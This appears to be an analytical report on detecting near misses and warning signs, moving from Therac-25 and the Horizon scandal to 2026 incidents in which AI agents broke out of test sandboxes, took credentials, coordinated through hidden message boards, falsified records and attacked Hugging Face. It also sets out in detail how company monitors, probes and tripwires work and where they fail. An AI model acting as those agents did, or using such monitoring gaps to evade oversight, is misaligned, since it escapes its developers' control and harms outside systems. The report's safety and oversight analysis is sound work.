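| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have done it |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL ruled out both the machine and operator error |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | AECL could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electric shock |
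| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The hospital's physicist reproduced the fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | AECL found a different software error |

Six serious accidents among 11 machines is a very high rate, but each hospital saw only its own patients. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 people with its machine over two years without apparent trouble. After the first overdose there, the hospital's physicist asked AECL about other cases. AECL's staff replied that they knew of none, even though the company had already investigated the injury in Ontario. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the machine overdosed another patient four days later.

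This time the physicist, Fritz Hager, and the machine's operator worked out how to trigger the fault. If the operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, the machine could fire a beam intended for one kind of treatment while set up for another. AECL could not reproduce the fault earlier, partly because its engineers typed more slowly than an experienced operator.

The same software error had also been causing near misses in an older model, the Therac-20, which had separate hardware that cut off the beam. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew more often when new students arrived and entered commands in unusual ways. The staff considered the blown fuses a nuisance and, until they heard about Texas, had no reason to see them as overdoses that the hardware had prevented. AECL had removed most of that hardware from the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

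### Horizon: a fault that looked like theft

The hospitals at least knew that their patients were injured, whereas in the British Post Office scandal the people in charge mistook the victims for criminals. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Errors in the software sometimes made it look as though money was missing. The Post Office blamed the self-employed sub-postmasters who ran most of the branches, and secured about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015. Other prosecutors brought the total above 900.

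Much of the evidence against Horizon disappeared as the cases went on. When sub-postmasters covered shortfalls from their savings, the books balanced. Others pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, and their convictions seemed to show that Horizon was good at catching dishonest people. Many sub-postmasters later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided it.

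The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions in 2024. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce false figures. The lag was short for those employees, compared with about 20 years for the courts.

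Comparing branches could have revealed the problem much earlier. If losses jump in many branches soon after they get the same new software, a sudden outbreak of theft is an unlikely explanation. But investigators examined each case separately, and theft seemed plausible in each one. Errors by an AI system that flags suspected fraud could go unnoticed in the same way if its operators count every unchallenged penalty as a correct detection.

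### The school in Minab

With Horizon, the computer's role was clear once people accepted that it could be wrong. AI's role is disputed in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although nobody disputes the harm: about 120 children were killed. The strike took place during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

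Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

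These statements don't necessarily conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that an old record listed the school as a military building, the software displayed the record accurately, and an officer approved the strike after a quick look. The software would have worked as designed, so Palantir would be right. But if the software also encouraged commanders to approve targets faster than anyone could check them, the officials who blame over-reliance on AI would be right too.

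A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people would have been working in parallel. If one target record in 500 were dangerously out of date and human checks caught half of those, a force that struck 50 targets a day would act on such a record about once every 20 days. A force that struck 1,000 a day would do so about once a day. An investigator who examined any one of those mistaken strikes would find an old record and a hurried officer. The file on that strike wouldn't show the effect of AI, which would be visible only in the total number of strikes.

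Any one of several changes might have saved the school, such as a recent photograph, attention to a warning or a slower pace. Every organisation involved can therefore truthfully point to a cause that was someone else's responsibility. To judge how much AI contributed, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed, which warnings reached the people who approved the strike and how long they spent on it. Anonymous officials' accounts can't establish that, and Amodei's answer suggests that the developer of a model inside a military system may not have the records.

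### How silence becomes evidence of safety

An unrecognised failure also leaves a clean record, and people use clean records to make decisions, as the hospital in Tyler did when it resumed treatment.

As with searches of old transcripts, a clean record is more reassuring when a problem was more likely to be noticed. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous tendency, and assumes that such a tendency would have caused an incident by now. If the company had a 90% chance of detecting that incident, finding none should lower its estimate to about 1%. If it had only a 20% chance, finding none should lower the estimate to about 8%. In both cases the company can truthfully report that it has found no incidents.

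Anthropic used a clean record in this way in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026. It had promised such reports for its most advanced models as part of its safety policy. The report covers the risk that the model might, on its own initiative, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible".

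Most of the case rested on tests of the model's behaviour, limits to its abilities and Anthropic's safeguards, but part of it relied on the absence of known incidents. Anthropic reasoned that people had used its earlier models so widely that warning signs would probably have appeared if any of those models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals. It expected affected users to report a significant fraction of the most consequential incidents, even where it did no monitoring. It also wrote that its security monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI with a seriously misaligned goal.

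By then, an early version of Opus 4.6 had already carried out the January break-in that Anthropic discovered only in August. This one test incident doesn't refute the expectation about users, which concerned models in public use. But it shows that a model could break into real systems for hours without anyone alerting Anthropic, as far as is known.

Anthropic disclosed many of the gaps in its monitoring. For more than 90% of employees, an AI monitor covered at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands in Anthropic's main coding tool. Automated monitors did not cover all internal use, and they covered no use by outside customers. The company had not tested the monitoring process from end to end, and had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably its staff reported bad behaviour. A careful reader could therefore have given less weight to the lack of reported incidents, but the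 argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice a serious incident, and the company gave no estimate of that.

Outside reviewers also relied on the lack of reported major incidents. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed with the rating but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected that there was more.

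### Would knowing about January have changed the rating?

Anthropic could plausibly have kept the rating even if it had known about the January break-in. The February assessment was mainly about hidden, persistent goals, and Anthropic later found no sign, in any of its models' four intrusions, of a goal beyond completing the exercise. It had also reported in February that Opus 4.6 could be over-eager, for example by sending unauthorised emails or grabbing login tokens, and had judged such behaviour unlikely to lead to catastrophe. It could have treated the break-in as a more serious case of this known fault.

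Anthropic had listed findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One was an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action by a model that had passed an alignment audit, if the action could substantially raise the risk of sabotage. An early version of the model might not have undergone that audit, so a strict reader could have decided that the January case did not qualify.

On the other hand, the break-in would have weakened evidence Anthropic was relying on. In February the company was treating an audit as one of the main reasons for confidence, but in September it acknowledged that similar pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It would also have had to explain why the statement about its security monitoring was reassuring when that monitoring had missed a real intrusion.

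Anthropic's actions in August are the best guide to what it might have done in February. Its company-wide *Risk Report* of February 2026 had put the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings at "very low". In a spring assessment, Anthropic kept that rating but said the risk was higher than before, after seeing a model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. On 14 August it raised the rating to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating to reflect greater uncertainty. A Claude model with access to internal messages reviewed the assessment and found that senior staff had argued both for and against the change.

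When Anthropic knew of three comparable intrusions, it kept its reasoning and raised the rating one step. By then it also had more capable models and the example of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, so a single break-in in January would have given it less reason to raise the rating. It might have made the same one-step change, or only written a more cautious paragraph.

Anthropic did correct a February rating for a different danger, raising the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It made the change after learning that its bioweapon filters had been off for some contractor conversations from May 2025. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logs that might have revealed the gap, and the February assessment had not considered those contractor platforms at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security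 blog, rightly keeps this correction separate from the new misalignment rating. Even so, the correction shows that a hidden failure had made one of the company's published judgements too favourable.

The labels are too vague to rely on heavily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and said he would lean towards "medium". He also asked why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice a misaligned model when it had overlooked open internet access in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic could answer that it monitors everyday internal use more closely than it monitored those tests, but that claim would need its own evidence.

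Reading the January transcript that month would probably have affected Anthropic's tests more than its rating. Anthropic could then have checked the other environments from the same outside firm and might well have prevented the intrusions that began in April.

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic again cited experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe and pervasive hidden misalignment unlikely. METR's reviewers were less impressed this time. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version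 also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing.

A model's limited ability is a better reason for confidence than a clean record, because testers can measure ability without waiting for something to go wrong. But this reason is temporary, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities.

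## What would count as an early warning?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person sees a danger where another sees a minor bug. He is objecting to people who doubt that AI is dangerous, who often say they will take the risk seriously once they see a warning shot. His main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that appeared in 2023. Sydney threatened users but could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny and made memes of them. Branwen expects other early failures to look just as amateurish, because a system that tries to do harm and fails will usually seem incompetent.

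He calls the usual standard circular, because people promise to be convinced by whatever event convinces them. *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that AI systems have already tried to escape, though only some of the time and in contrived tests, and that the response was "more or less, a collective shrug".

One remedy is to write the criteria down before anything happens. A company can estimate how far a sign must shift the odds to justify acting. For example, if pausing a test costs $200,000 and would prevent a $20 million intrusion into another company, the pause is worth the money whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 1%. If that chance is normally one in 1,000, responders need a sign about ten times as common in dangerous runs as in harmless ones. A sign that appears in nearly every run can't raise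 the chance that much, however alarming it looks. All these figures would be guesses, but agreeing on them beforehand leaves a company less room to adjust them when a release date is close.

### Two published tests

Advocates of a halt to superintelligence research have drawn up one test of whether an event would move governments to act. The event must be likely to happen early enough for a response, and it must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. The public must blame AI and turn against its further development, and a workable policy must be ready. A pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help could kill millions and still fail this test, because investigators might never establish the system's role, and governments might respond by using more AI to prevent the next pandemic.

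Most of these conditions concern how people react, which is a poor guide to how much they can learn from an event. Bert Dunn's memo about the Davis-Besse reactor was neither vivid nor sudden, yet it closely described the accident that later happened at Three Mile Island. Surprise is a more useful condition, because an event that everyone predicted gives nobody a reason to change their mind, but it depends on the observer. Cal Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI staff were "unsurprised" by the attack on Hugging Face. The company had been warned that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

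The other test is based on how AI systems behave. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. The paper was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and published five months before the Hugging Face attack. It defines an "indicator" as a behaviour that would in theory signal a loss of control, and an "indication" as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

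The indications then determine a warning level from 0 to 5.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
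| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation.

The Hugging Face attack shows that the levels are hard to apply, and that a company that wanted a reassuring answer could find one. The attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents collected credentials without permission, coordinated in ways that got around human control, and falsified parts of their own records. Those actions match three indicators, and together with the concealment and the real harm they point to Level 4. Verma's question would put the attack at Level 3 at most, because OpenAI managed to stop the agents.

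Some of the indicators are also too broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include both an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 attempts and a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. Insecure code is a real problem, but human programmers write it too, so it is weak evidence that anyone is about to lose control of a model. By February 2026 all seven indicators had appeared somewhere. The framework is therefore more useful as a common vocabulary than as an early warning, and the researchers took no position on which level the world had reached.

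### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The American nuclear industry has a more exact method. In 1978 a review panel recommended that regulators analyse the precursors of serious accidents, and after Three Mile Island the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to do so. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps.

Nuclear power plants have to report certain faults and shutdowns. A contractor screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. An analyst assesses the rest using a computer model of the plant, which contains the ways its equipment and operators could fail and the probability of each failure. If a simple calculation can't rule an event out, the analyst marks whatever failed at the plant as failed in the model. The model then calculates the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed,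 damaging the reactor core. A second analyst reviews the work, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

If the event disrupted the plant's operation, as a loss of outside power does, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If a piece of equipment was merely out of order, the score is the extra probability of core damage over the time it was unavailable. For example, if a broken pump raises the risk by one in 10,000 per year and stays broken for about a tenth of a year, the score is about one in 100,000.

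An event that scores at least one in a million is a precursor. The Commission uses a higher threshold for some shutdowns so that routine ones don't count. An event that scores at least one in 1,000 is a "significant precursor", which the Commission has to report to Congress. The most recent significant precursor on its 2024 list dates from 2002.

| Event | What happened | Estimated chance of core damage |
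|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled safety systems | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments misled operators, and a steam generator boiled dry | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspectors found damage to the reactor vessel's head, along with other faults | 0.6% |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |

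The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the Commission's 1982 estimate for Browns Ferry as 39%, which agrees with the rounded figure.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time. A plant may discover in a monthly test that one emergency generator has been broken since the previous test, and its records may show that the backup was away for maintenance for five of those days. Neither fault looks serious alone, but together they left the plant without a working generator for five days. Nobody at OpenAI was making this kind of comparison when one team saw agents online in May and another found them scanning its network in June.

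The 1977 event at Davis-Besse barely qualified as significant, with a score 300 times lower than Rancho Seco's, yet it resembled the accident at Three Mile Island more closely than any other event in the table. The score measures how near one plant came to disaster on one day, but not how easily the same thing could happen elsewhere at a worse moment. A useful assessment of an AI near miss would need to cover both. A narrow escape from a freak accident may deserve less attention than a milder near miss whose cause is still present in every test.

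### Three safeguards, two of them broken

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose three safeguards stand between an agent and the outside world, and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. All three will fail together one time in 1,000. If the first two fail and the third holds, the nuclear method scores the event at 10%, because that was the chance that the last safeguard would fail too.

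That figure still depends on the safeguards failing independently, and the two failures are a reason to doubt that they do. In eight of 1,000 hypothetical escape attempts, the agent has found a single weakness that defeats all three safeguards, such as a password that opens everything. In the other 992, the safeguards fail independently, so the first two fail together about ten times by coincidence. Investigators who know only that two safeguards have failed could be looking at any of these 18 cases. The third safeguard will fail in all eight cases with the shared weakness and in about one of the other ten, which makes nine out of 18, or 50%.

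A shared weakness was less than 1% likely before the event, but it accounts for most of the danger afterwards. Responders should therefore find out why the first two safeguards failed before trusting the third.

Numbers like these are much less certain for AI than for reactors. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and core damage is a definite physical state. Even so, their models have gaps. Some left out earthquakes until December 2017, and most still leave out fires inside the plant, which caused the highest score in the table. Analysts have to estimate those risks separately.

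Nobody has comparable records for a sandbox that holds a model trained last month. There is no agreed equivalent of core damage either, so one analyst might calculate the chance of a stolen database and another the chance of permanently losing control of a model. The hardest problem is that a capable agent, unlike a valve, may look for ways to make the safeguards fail, trying thousands of routes until it finds a weakness they all share. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the July attack. In its technical report, it recommends several independent controls for each security goal and warns that models may attack the controls themselves.

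An AI company that announced a 37% chance of catastrophe would therefore be claiming precision it doesn't have. But its staff can still establish the facts behind such an estimate: which safeguards failed, which remain, and whether the remaining ones depend on the same software, password or contractor.

### Signs that would justify action

The 2026 incidents and the nuclear method suggest a short list of warning signs. Staff can observe each one without settling what a model's underlying goals are, and each points to a particular response.

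| Sign | Why it shifts the odds | Action it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses boundaries in several unrelated tasks | The cause is probably in the model and will follow it elsewhere | Restrict the model in all settings until tests have found the cause |
| Agents meant to be separate exchange messages | One agent's discovery can now reach all the others | Pause every run that shares the system |
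| Two safeguards fail through the same component | The remaining safeguards may have the same weakness | Stop until a barrier that doesn't use that component is in place |
| Agents falsify or delete records | Transcripts are no longer reliable evidence | Compare them with logs that the agents cannot reach |
| Serious violations become more common during training | Training may be rewarding them | Halt the training run and correct the rewards |
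| Outsiders find an incident first | The company's own monitoring has missed at least one case | Search old records, with outside help |

OpenAI's review of its training records found that agents tried to get around restrictions in unrelated tasks. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site display a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had unrestricted privileges, and used them to take over the machine and change the time. Other agents probed for internet access because of a spreadsheet, or broke into a testing tool to copy a piece of software. Because the tasks were unrelated, a fault in one exercise can't explain all three cases. In each task, the agent met an obstacle it had no legitimate way around, so it may be useful to test what a model does when it is stuck.

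A rising rate of violations is a useful early warning only if the company runs the same detector on earlier and later versions of the model and tracks serious violations separately from trivial ones.

Outsiders usually discover an incident too late to stop it, but their discovery can still be an early warning of the next one. In July OpenAI's agents created nearly a million shortened web links and used them to store information for their attacks. Engineers at Parse, a start-up, found the links by searching public data, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. OpenAI replied that this was consistent with what it was already investigating, and that checking all the cases and notifying those affected would take months. When outsiders can find this much, a company should assume that its own list of incidents is incomplete.

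Ordinary reward hacking is not in the table because it is too common to be a useful warning. OpenAI found that the vast majority of its models' cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Sometimes developers want a model to find a clever shortcut. If every shortcut set off an alarm, staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

### Applying the signs to 27 June

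Two of the six signs were visible to OpenAI's on-call responders when they let the hacking test continue on 27 June. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, and two safeguards had failed through the same component.

The situation was close to the worked example. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents apart from one another, out of the rest of the research network and off the internet. The responders knew that the first two barriers had failed, both through the package service. The internet barrier depended on the same service. Even without knowing about earlier events, they had good reason to put the risk of a failure there nearer to 50% than 10%. Agents had already got through that barrier a month before, and another team at OpenAI had seen it happen.

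Nobody had put together two other warning signs. Agents had been crossing boundaries in unrelated training tasks since May, and serious violations had become more frequent during training, though OpenAI measured that increase only after the attack. Either sign would have justified restricting the model as well as stopping the run.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is an improvement because responders must justify continuing the activity. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have stopped the run even if responders had thought the behaviour acceptable for a hacking test. But the rule would have applied only if someone had classed a network scan as one of the most severe alerts, which is easy to get wrong during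 a test of hacking skills. A list of specific warning signs would make the decision depend less on individual judgement.

The Hugging Face case is a weak test of the list, however, because the signs are partly based on it. Anthropic's January break-in is a harder test. Little is public about it, but nothing known from before the break-in matches any of the six signs, so the list would probably have missed it. A company should also check the signs against thousands of runs that ended harmlessly. If agents exchange messages in a tenth of those runs, that sign is too common to justify a pause every time, and the company would need a narrower version, such as messages that contain passwords or instructions for an attack.

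### How close did the Hugging Face attack come to catastrophe?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the most alarming estimate. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This was her personal view of how far the agents' behaviour had advanced, not a 50% probability that AI will take over.

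Cotra had in mind a route in which agents would first establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They would then weaken its monitoring, draw in newer models, and gain control as the company handed them more of its work. At the end of August she thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

Some of what happened fits the early part of that route. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service, and used them to regain administrator control. Nobody had told them to continue the earlier agents' work. But OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated scorers, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to pass a test. Cotra accepts that the agents weren't trying hard to hide from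 people, but she worries that they could have done so if they had focused on it.

The 50% figure has no defined scale, because nobody knows how many steps a takeover would require or which would be the hardest. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a more usable measure. It rates a loss of control by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The Hugging Face attack had low severity and greater, though still limited, persistence. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they were using for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

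OpenAI called the attack both a "warning shot" and an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Both descriptions can be true if the combination is rare today but will soon be common. But its individual elements were not very rare even in July. Unsolved tasks made up a large part of the test, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also started another message board about five hours before the main one, but it attracted fewer users.

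Other organisations have had similar cases. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* cites attacks on real targets by models that Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute were testing, though many of those models also had their usual safeguards switched off. No other known case involved hundreds of agents attacking one company, so "outlier" fairly describes the scale of the incident but not the behaviour.

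Sceptics think that both Cotra and OpenAI make too much of the attack. Newport, a computer scientist, argued in July that such a test requires breaking into servers, so he blamed unpredictable software and a careless company rather than a rogue agent. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also blames neglect of basic engineering. She adds that talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI by excusing the company and advertising its models. An article in Lawfare similarly criticises the hype but accepts that something real happened.

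The criticism of OpenAI is well founded, but it doesn't make the attack less serious. An unpredictable model used carelessly can do great damage whether or not it has intentions of its own. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research called the agent rogue only in the sense that it had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, without necessarily developing malicious goals. Newport also wrote before the fuller accounts appeared. He described a single system looking for answers, but about 700 agents took part, and most already had their answers.

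The newsletter AI Central goes further and argues that each of the 2026 incidents "deflated" on inspection. It says that the public can't tell a threat from "a routine software bug", because nobody reports how often AI systems work normally. Counts of incidents do mean little without the number of runs. But reactors also work normally on almost every day of the year, and the nuclear programme exists because core damage is too rare to learn from. The comparison with a bug is also flawed, because a patched bug normally stays fixed. After OpenAI repaired its package service in early July, agents found a different way through it within hours of the tests resuming.

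On present evidence, the attack was a strong warning that similar intrusions would follow wherever capable agents faced weak barriers. It is much weaker evidence of how far away a takeover is. Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the interpretations.

If the attack was an outlier, removing any one of the conditions behind it should nearly eliminate the behaviour. OpenAI could run the same models on tasks that are all solvable, or with no way to exchange messages, and publish the rates. As a first step, it has repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for its public products. In some of these trials, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that ordinary precautions work. But the company measured the drop on a single benchmark, and a large reduction can leave many cases. If models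 attacked outside systems in 5% of runs, a hundredfold drop would leave 500 such runs in every million.

If poor engineering at one company caused the problem, better-run laboratories should see far fewer such attempts when they give their own models the same tasks in a properly sealed environment. If rates are similar everywhere, the cause is more likely to be how the industry trains its models.

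Cotra's reading predicts that agents will start to hide from people and survive attempts to remove them. Researchers could tell agents in a sealed test that a person will read their transcripts, and see whether the agents falsify records more or less often. They could also shut down a group of agents, start a newer model in the same environment, and check whether it takes up the earlier agents' work, as happened by accident on 19 July.

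The most useful missing evidence concerns what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called the takeover of those systems "probably the most alarming event in this whole episode", partly because no outsider has publicly assessed it. The records OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues stopped too early to cover it. A later review may also be harder to trust. Ryan Greenblatt, one of those investigators, had no strong reason to think the AI model helping with their analysis would sabotage it, but he doubts this will remain true of future models.

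## What monitoring could catch a near miss in time?

An AI company can learn of a near miss from a network or security alert, an automated review of its models' reasoning and actions, a search of stored transcripts, or a report from a user or an affected outsider. Staff then have to decide what the signal means. Each of these sources misses things that another might catch, and some are much faster than others.

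### Network and security alerts

Security tools monitor the computers rather than the model. They record which machines exchange data, which accounts log in and which programs start, and raise an alarm when activity departs from the usual pattern. All three alerts that OpenAI received around the time of the Hugging Face attack were of this kind: a scan of its research network on 27 June, a crashed service on 5 July and unusual use of credentials on 19 July. General network monitoring also alerted the UK AI Security Institute to its own incident.

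These tools are fast, but they have trouble with activity that uses permitted routes. Agents built the first message board in May with a shared login that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. They didn't need to exploit any flaw to post there, so a tool that looks for break-ins had nothing to detect. The earliest agent file OpenAI has since found on that service dates from 20 April, 18 days before the failed attempt to get online on 8 May.

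OpenAI is now adding sensors to individual machines, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task has a reason to touch. A fake password left in a file would be one example. Almost any use of the password would be a violation, so it would cause few false alarms, but it would not detect an agent that never came across it.

### Automated review of reasoning and actions

A network log can show that an agent contacted a server, but it rarely shows why. To find the reason, companies use one AI model to read another's transcripts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), an early test of this method, found that when models planned to cheat on a task, they often stated the plan in their written reasoning, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". The researchers also doubted that people could do this monitoring themselves, because it is impractical for anyone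 to check 10,000 lines of complex code from a model that programs better than they do.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described its current monitoring system, which spends little computing power on most activity and much more on suspicious cases, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers called activation probes first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. Training runs for the most advanced models and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, skip the probes and go straight to the second model.

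For sensitive work, OpenAI has added another automated step that compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. This could help with cases like the scan of 27 June. A scan is ambiguous during a hacking test, but the transcript may show what the agent was trying to reach.

OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This catches few of the incidents the probes miss, since each has only a 5% chance of being sampled. The sample is more useful for finding kinds of incident that the probes repeatedly miss. If they had missed 200 incidents of the same kind, about ten would be in the sample, and engineers could then retrain the probes to recognise them.

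Automated review is useful only where a company has switched it on. Before July, OpenAI aimed its reasoning monitors mainly at employees' use of coding agents rather than at tests and training. It says it now monitors every evaluation, every environment with tools and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors most of the work done by somewhat weaker models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers.

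Most of these checks happen after the agent has acted. In its August risk report, Anthropic treats such "asynchronous" monitoring separately from measures that block an action beforehand. Codex has a blocking check in which another model reviews an agent's request to do something that requires extra permissions, and either stops it or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of transcripts from the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Blocking can prevent harm that later review would only record, but each false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

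A reviewer that examines one step or one agent at a time can also miss a danger spread across many. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that risk can build up over a long interaction in which each step looks acceptable, and they recommend judging the whole sequence. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only one agent's note asking for a missing file, which looks harmless, could miss the more worrying pattern of hundreds of supposedly separate agents answering one another's notes.

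### Searches of stored transcripts

A company can search old records to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the largest public example. Searches can also reveal trends that no single alert could show. OpenAI learned only by reviewing old training records that its models had been probing their surroundings more often as training went on.

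The drawback of periodic searches is that they are slow. If a company searches its records every 30 days, the average delay between an incident and the next search is 15 days. An intrusion that lasts 24 hours has about a one in 30 chance of being under way when a search begins. Periodic searches therefore seldom stop an intrusion in progress, but they can prevent the next one if the same fault is still there.

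A company could search continuously, but that amounts to automated review and has the same drawbacks. Searching only when something suggests a new question, such as another company's disclosure, takes fewer resources. Anthropic did this in July, too late to prevent the break-ins it found.

### Reports from users and affected outsiders

People elsewhere can sometimes see the effects of a problem when the developer's own records show no sign of it, or show one that its monitors miss. In a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitors therefore reported at most about 62% of the known incidents, and a smaller share of all incidents if some were never discovered.

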